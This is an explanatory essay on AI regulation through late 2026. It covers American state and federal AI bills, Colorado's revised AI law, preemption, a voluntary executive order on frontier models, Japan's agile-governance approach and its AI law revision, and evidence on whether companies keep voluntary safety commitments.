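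Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that three more bills in the Senate had no date for a vote that week, including Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

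State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report these figures but warn that "AI legislation" covers subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems. Nearly all states have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half restrict deceptive AI in election campaigns. Federal judges have blocked the election laws in California and Hawaii on free speech grounds. Far fewer states regulate the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has a similar law.

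Counting statutes therefore overstates how much states regulate, but it shows that American legislators can pass AI laws while the technology is changing. They have done so most readily where the harm is easy to describe and few people defend it.

### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado passed a more demanding law, the AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 despite his "reservations," according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act imposed a duty of reasonable care against discrimination and required risk management programs and impact assessments. These requirements were due to start on February 1, 2026.

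Colorado legislators spent 2025 trying to amend the state's comprehensive AI law but could not agree how, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). That August they delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

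Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, 13 days after its introduction.

The new law is weaker, dropping the requirement to guard against discrimination and focusing on informing people. An employer that uses software to help decide whom to hire must tell applicants so. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain what part the software played, and the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The duties take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower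 Statute* (2026) cautions that xAI's lawsuit could delay them.

Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and told reporters, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Legislators took two years to agree on how much to require of companies, then passed the replacement in 13 days. Progress in AI had little to do with the delay. Employers were already using software to rank applicants when Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and they still were in 2026.

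### The fight over preemption

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Supporters, including the policy analyst Adam Thierer, argue that AI developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents fear that Congress will override state laws and put little in their place.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as the law firm Taft recounts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). The order could not invalidate those laws by itself, but Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, links it to the department's intervention in the Colorado case.

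In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the next attempt. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Readers disagreed about how far the preemption clause reached. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, while Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it "sweeping." Bullock considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought the clause made it worse than nothing. Industry, civil society and labor groups objected to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

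Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the parts on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with." He wanted Congress to rely on independent verifiers rather than detailed rules. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking instead for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further.

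### Does Executive Order 14409 bind anyone?

The White House acted on AI while Congress was still arguing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Bullock writes that the model's hacking abilities changed how Trump administration officials talked about AI risk. The president planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but pulled back because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

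*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They may also help choose which partners get it early, so that those partners can strengthen their defenses.

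The order binds federal agencies but not AI companies. It describes the arrangement as voluntary and rules out using it to require a license or approval for new models. It gives no one the right to sue the government for failing to follow it. A later president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework was complete.

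In practice companies may have less choice than the text implies. On September 29 the White House issued another order, on "super intelligence," along with an accord with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Yet by December the SI Force, a White House body, had given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They write that a bill requiring government approval before release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does. A company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse, and it cannot appeal the request as it could a regulator's order.

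### The bills pending in December 2026

Hashim and colleagues compare three federal proposals for advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which is a sharp change from June.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What developers would have to do |
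|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards, and accept liability when their models do unintended harm to others |

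The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

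### Technical change or political disagreement?

Polls show that people want action on AI but have little faith that government can deliver it, so public indifference is a poor explanation for lawmakers' delay. According to Hashim and colleagues, a poll published by their newsletter, *Transformer*, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center report from February 2026 that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

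But neither result shows what caused it. People may doubt the government because they think AI is too complicated for it to handle, or because they expect Congress not to act on any issue. And a voter who wants AI to slow down may have no view on preemption or liability, the issues on which legislators and lobbyists have disagreed.

The dates are better evidence, and most of them suggest that politics caused the delays. Political disagreement delayed Colorado's law and the federal bills, and an argument about competitiveness delayed the June executive order. New AI abilities more often made governments act faster. ChatGPT led the EU to write its chapter on general-purpose models, and an executive order followed Mythos by about two months. This is consistent with Marchant's account of slow institutions, since he expected legislatures to wait for a crisis.

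Technical change explains more of what happens after a law passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, while the jump in results on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests took less than eight months. Even if Congress passed the act in the first week of January 2027, those provisions would not apply until July 2028, 67 months after ChatGPT's release.

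## Can soft law and agile governance fill the gap?

Supporters of soft law think it can govern AI while legislators debate statutes, and perhaps permanently. One of the best-known is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Japan's economy ministry, METI, has developed a more elaborate alternative, in which the law sets goals and companies decide how to meet them.

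### Thierer's argument

Thierer starts from permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to build and sell new technology unless somebody can show a good reason to stop them. But in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) accepts that precautionary limits can be justified when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Someone who believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe could therefore accept his test and still reject his conclusions about AI.

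When a product does hurt people, he would rely on existing law, such as product liability, recall powers and bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. He would leave most of the rest to soft law, in which he includes technical standards, industry codes, private certification, agency guidance and "sandboxes," where companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision.

Thierer's reasons come from the pacing problem. He argues that Congress has too few staff and too many competing priorities, and that by the time its members begin to understand one technology, a more pressing one has arrived. Once they do regulate, they rarely revise the rules. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an old rule may still work, as the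 1890 antitrust statute did against Microsoft.

Thierer calls soft law the "second-best option," and he doesn't expect it to work alone. In his account, hard law backs it up, because a company that ignores an industry code may still face a lawsuit or action by a regulator.

### Why he wants Congress to bind the states

Thierer (2025), who distrusts rigid rules, nevertheless asked Congress for one in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, proposing a temporary ban on certain new AI rules at every level of government. Existing law would still apply. Small companies would get room to experiment, and officials would have time to find out which problems needed new rules.

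After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Thierer (2025) made a narrower request in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. He asked Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models and state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. Under his proposal, states could still enforce their general laws against harmful uses of AI and set policy on AI in policing, schools and elections. He argued that a company selling nationwide has to follow the rules of the strictest large state, so legislators in California or New York end up making policy for the whole country. He was also open to "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability.

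A binding law can protect a market from other binding laws without contradiction, but Thierer's account of Congress counts against his proposed moratorium. If Congress seldom revisits the laws it passes, it may not lift the moratorium when the evidence changes. His own precedents may have been good policies, but they illustrate this risk because neither was a short pause. Congress limited internet taxes in 1998 and made the limit permanent in 2016, and its 2004 restriction on regulating commercial human spaceflight still runs until 2028. Blocking state rules would also remove some of the hard law that he expects soft law to rely on.

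### How agile governance is supposed to work

METI's approach, agile governance, means setting goals instead of detailed rules, and repeatedly revising how to meet them based on monitoring and evaluation. The ministry set it out in a series of reports called *Governance Innovation*, beginning in 2020. In the first, METI's study group argued that technology changes quickly but the purposes of law, such as safety, privacy and fair competition, change little. It therefore recommended that legislators write these purposes into law, and that companies, users and outside experts draw up non-binding guidelines on how to achieve them. A company could depart from the guidelines if it achieved the goal another way and explained how, which METI calls "comply and explain."

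METI's favorite example is industrial plants that handle high-pressure gas. Japanese law required operators to shut down every year for a safety inspection, on the assumption that people would inspect by eye or by tapping with a hammer. Since 2017, according to METI's 2022 report, a plant with new technology such as real-time sensors and an advanced risk-management system can run for up to eight years without a shutdown, though its operator must still carry out inspections.

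The 2021 report describes the cycle that METI wants companies and governments to follow. Applied to a gas plant, it would go roughly like this:

1. The operator analyzes what could go wrong.
2. It sets a goal, such as preventing dangerous leaks.
3. It designs sensors, procedures and lines of responsibility to meet the goal.
4. It runs the plant, monitors the data and explains its controls to the people they affect.
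5. It checks the results, and redesigns the controls if they missed the goal.
6. It looks again at outside conditions, and changes the goal itself if necessary.

The last step is a change from the 2020 report, which treated goals as fairly stable. By 2021 the study group thought goals would keep shifting with technology.

This approach keeps hard law alongside soft law. A statute still requires the plant to be safe, and the government decides which plants qualify for longer runs. METI also admits that broad goals give officials more discretion, make it harder for companies to know what the law forbids, and may lead firms without experts to do too much or too little. Guidelines help, but METI concedes that they can fall behind too, and that they hinder innovation if officials enforce them like law.

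AI makes the monitoring harder. Suppose a government replaced speed limits for self-driving cars with a target of being at least as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to show that a car met such a target. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a self-driving car had the same death rate, r, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, or 275 million miles. To show that they met the target, a hundred cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for about 12.5 years without a death, and a company that rewrote the software in the meantime might have to start again.

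Regulators can judge a car's safety sooner by counting minor crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones, but then they have to assume that a car with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. A rare catastrophe may have no minor version to count. Agile governance therefore works best where failures do limited harm and happen often enough for regulators to learn from them.

It also depends on honest data. METI uses the Volkswagen scandal to show how badly outside inspection works once software controls a product. Volkswagen's software made cars look cleaner during emissions tests and went undetected for about six years. But emissions limits are goals, and Volkswagen cheated even though it was free to choose how to meet them. A regulator who relies on companies to explain themselves therefore still needs some way to check what they say.

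### Japan's AI law, and its first revision

Japan passed an AI law on May 28, 2025, and it was fully in force by September 1. The law created a headquarters chaired by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member, and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan and guidelines. The government may also investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), but White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the law states no penalty for those that don't.

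Most of what companies did about AI risk therefore remained voluntary, apart from duties under older laws. The guidelines encourage each organization to take measures that suit its circumstances but do not define what is suitable (Clifford Chance, *Still no fines, still no mandates*, 2026). In September 2026, the government adopted another non-binding code, this one on intellectual property, and members of the public doubted that it would work because companies could ignore it (Amber V, *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, 2026).

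Soft law did prove quick to revise. Japan's government adopted its national AI plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision the following June, largely because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had increased the risk of cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). Some of that speed came from limiting consultation. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that it had less than a week to comment, and asked for about a month. China's internet regulator had allowed a month for comments on its binding rules on generative AI.

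By autumn the government had decided that advice was not enough. On November 18, a working group that had first met on October 28 produced an outline for amending the law, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) reported. One reason the group gave was that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with official inquiries under the 2025 law.

Under the outline, companies that provide highly capable AI would have to guard against its misuse in cyberattacks or in attacks with biological, nuclear or similar weapons. They would also have to report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The rules would cover foreign services with enough users in Japan. A company would be penalized only if it failed to report or defied an order, not simply for having poor safeguards. For most other AI risks, Japan would keep its existing laws and guidelines.

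The companies that gave evidence to the working group disagreed about regulation. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced models, while Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that would apply before a product's release. A government panel outlined a bill on November 27, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), but ministers have yet to submit it to parliament. The working group had left open how capable a model must be to fall under the rules and how large the penalties should be.

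Critics of soft law can point out that a government committed to the voluntary approach found within 18 months that some companies would not answer its questions. But the 2025 law required the government to review how the law was working and change it if necessary, and the government is doing so. This resembles the cycle METI's study group described, though here it produced a proposal for hard law in the area where officials feared the worst harm.

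### Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore have also avoided a general AI statute, combining soft law on AI in general with binding law on narrower subjects. In 2023 the British government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a way to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Singapore publishes voluntary frameworks and testing tools, and added a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It passes statutes for particular harms, such as its 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates.

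### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Gary Marchant, whose argument about slow institutions opened the debate, and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, then his colleague at Arizona State University, built a database of 634 soft law programs for AI published between 2001 and 2019. Most dated from the last three years, so soft law did appear quickly. But about two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Some may have had private ones, and a program can influence people without enforcement. Still, the count suggests that organizations often published principles without following up on them.

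A better test is to take particular promises and check them. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 leading AI companies to make eight commitments on matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labeling AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the commitments into a detailed scoring system and applied it to what all 16 companies had made public. They published the results in 2025 as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

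OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score for that was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, not that the company had none. Companies have good reasons to keep some defenses secret. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them, and some commitments suited companies that train their own models better than those that build on other people's. The scores also don't measure what the pledges changed, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Still, the public could not verify many of the promises, so those promises put little pressure on the companies that made them.

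The next large set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks, including the point at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. Four more signed later. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos graded those 12 that month in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so many of the firms could have improved a good deal by imitating their competitors. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and the study graded documents, which may be better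 or worse than what the companies do in practice.

The Seoul commitments also gave no court or regulator the job of deciding whether a company had kept its word. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published details of the model's safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring them.

The pledges had some value. Before 2023, few companies had any written plan for catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 later required the largest developers to have such plans, and legislators could see from the voluntary versions what was practical.

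### The case for binding statutes

Some ethicists regard soft law as worse than a weak substitute, because companies can adopt ethical principles to look responsible and to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. They call this "ethics washing." The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the accusation as a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. He complained that industry had far more seats than ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines," uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and said that other members insisted on softening them into "critical concerns."

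Rights advocates add that an injured person cannot enforce soft law. Derek Mobley can sue Workday because Congress passed laws against discrimination. If his only protection had been a code of AI ethics signed by Workday, he could have complained to the company or the press, but he could not have sued.

Their proposals go well beyond turning existing codes into law. In *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and EPIC urged the US government to enforce existing laws at once, adopt simple prohibitions that companies cannot easily evade, and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. In a 2021 joint statement on the EU's draft AI Act, European Digital Rights, Access Now and more than 100 other groups asked for bans on uses such as predictive policing, assessments of how high-risk systems affect people's rights, and a right to complain and obtain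 a remedy.

They won part of this. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and, after some high-risk decisions, demand an explanation. But it gives victims no new right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Binding law can provide a remedy only if legislators include one. Companies also lobby over statutes as well as codes, and they campaigned to postpone the Act's high-risk rules.

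Defenders of soft law also reply that critics compare it with a statute that does not exist. When a legislature is deadlocked, the alternative to a pledge is often nothing. That is a fair point about Congress, but a weaker one if legislators delay a statute because companies have already made pledges. Companies at least presented the White House commitments as temporary, saying they would follow them until regulation covered the same ground.

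### Giving soft law some force

Marchant accepts much of the criticism. In a 2019 paper, *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he called the lack of enforcement the main weakness of soft law and looked for other institutions that could enforce it. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that ignores a recognized standard. Research funders and journals could require compliance from scientists, and government agencies could require it from suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it has done when companies violated their own privacy policies.

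All of these methods depend on someone with power choosing to use it. The trade commission can punish a company only for breaking a clear promise, so a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

The EU has gone further by tying a voluntary code to a binding duty. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that refuse must show compliance some other way. Most of the leading American developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The EU's approach is close to METI's design, and it gives companies a reason to sign that the Seoul commitments lacked.

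More recently, Marchant has proposed limiting the liability of companies that comply with private standards. American courts do not usually treat good industry practice as a complete defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the company responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Limiting liability in return for compliance would take away some of the courts' power to correct a slow industry, so it matters who writes the standard and how often they revise it.

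The reward must also exceed the cost of complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting a standard costs a company 10 and that it expects to pay 30 in damages over its AI. If the law halves damages for companies that comply, the company saves 15, which is more than the standard costs. But if victims can rarely prove their cases and the company expects to pay only 8, halving damages saves it 4, and even complete immunity would save it only 8. Leaving aside any accidents that the standard itself prevents, the company will ignore it. Marchant's plan therefore requires that injured people be able to win in court, and a legislature that wants companies to follow private standards may first have to make it easier to sue them.
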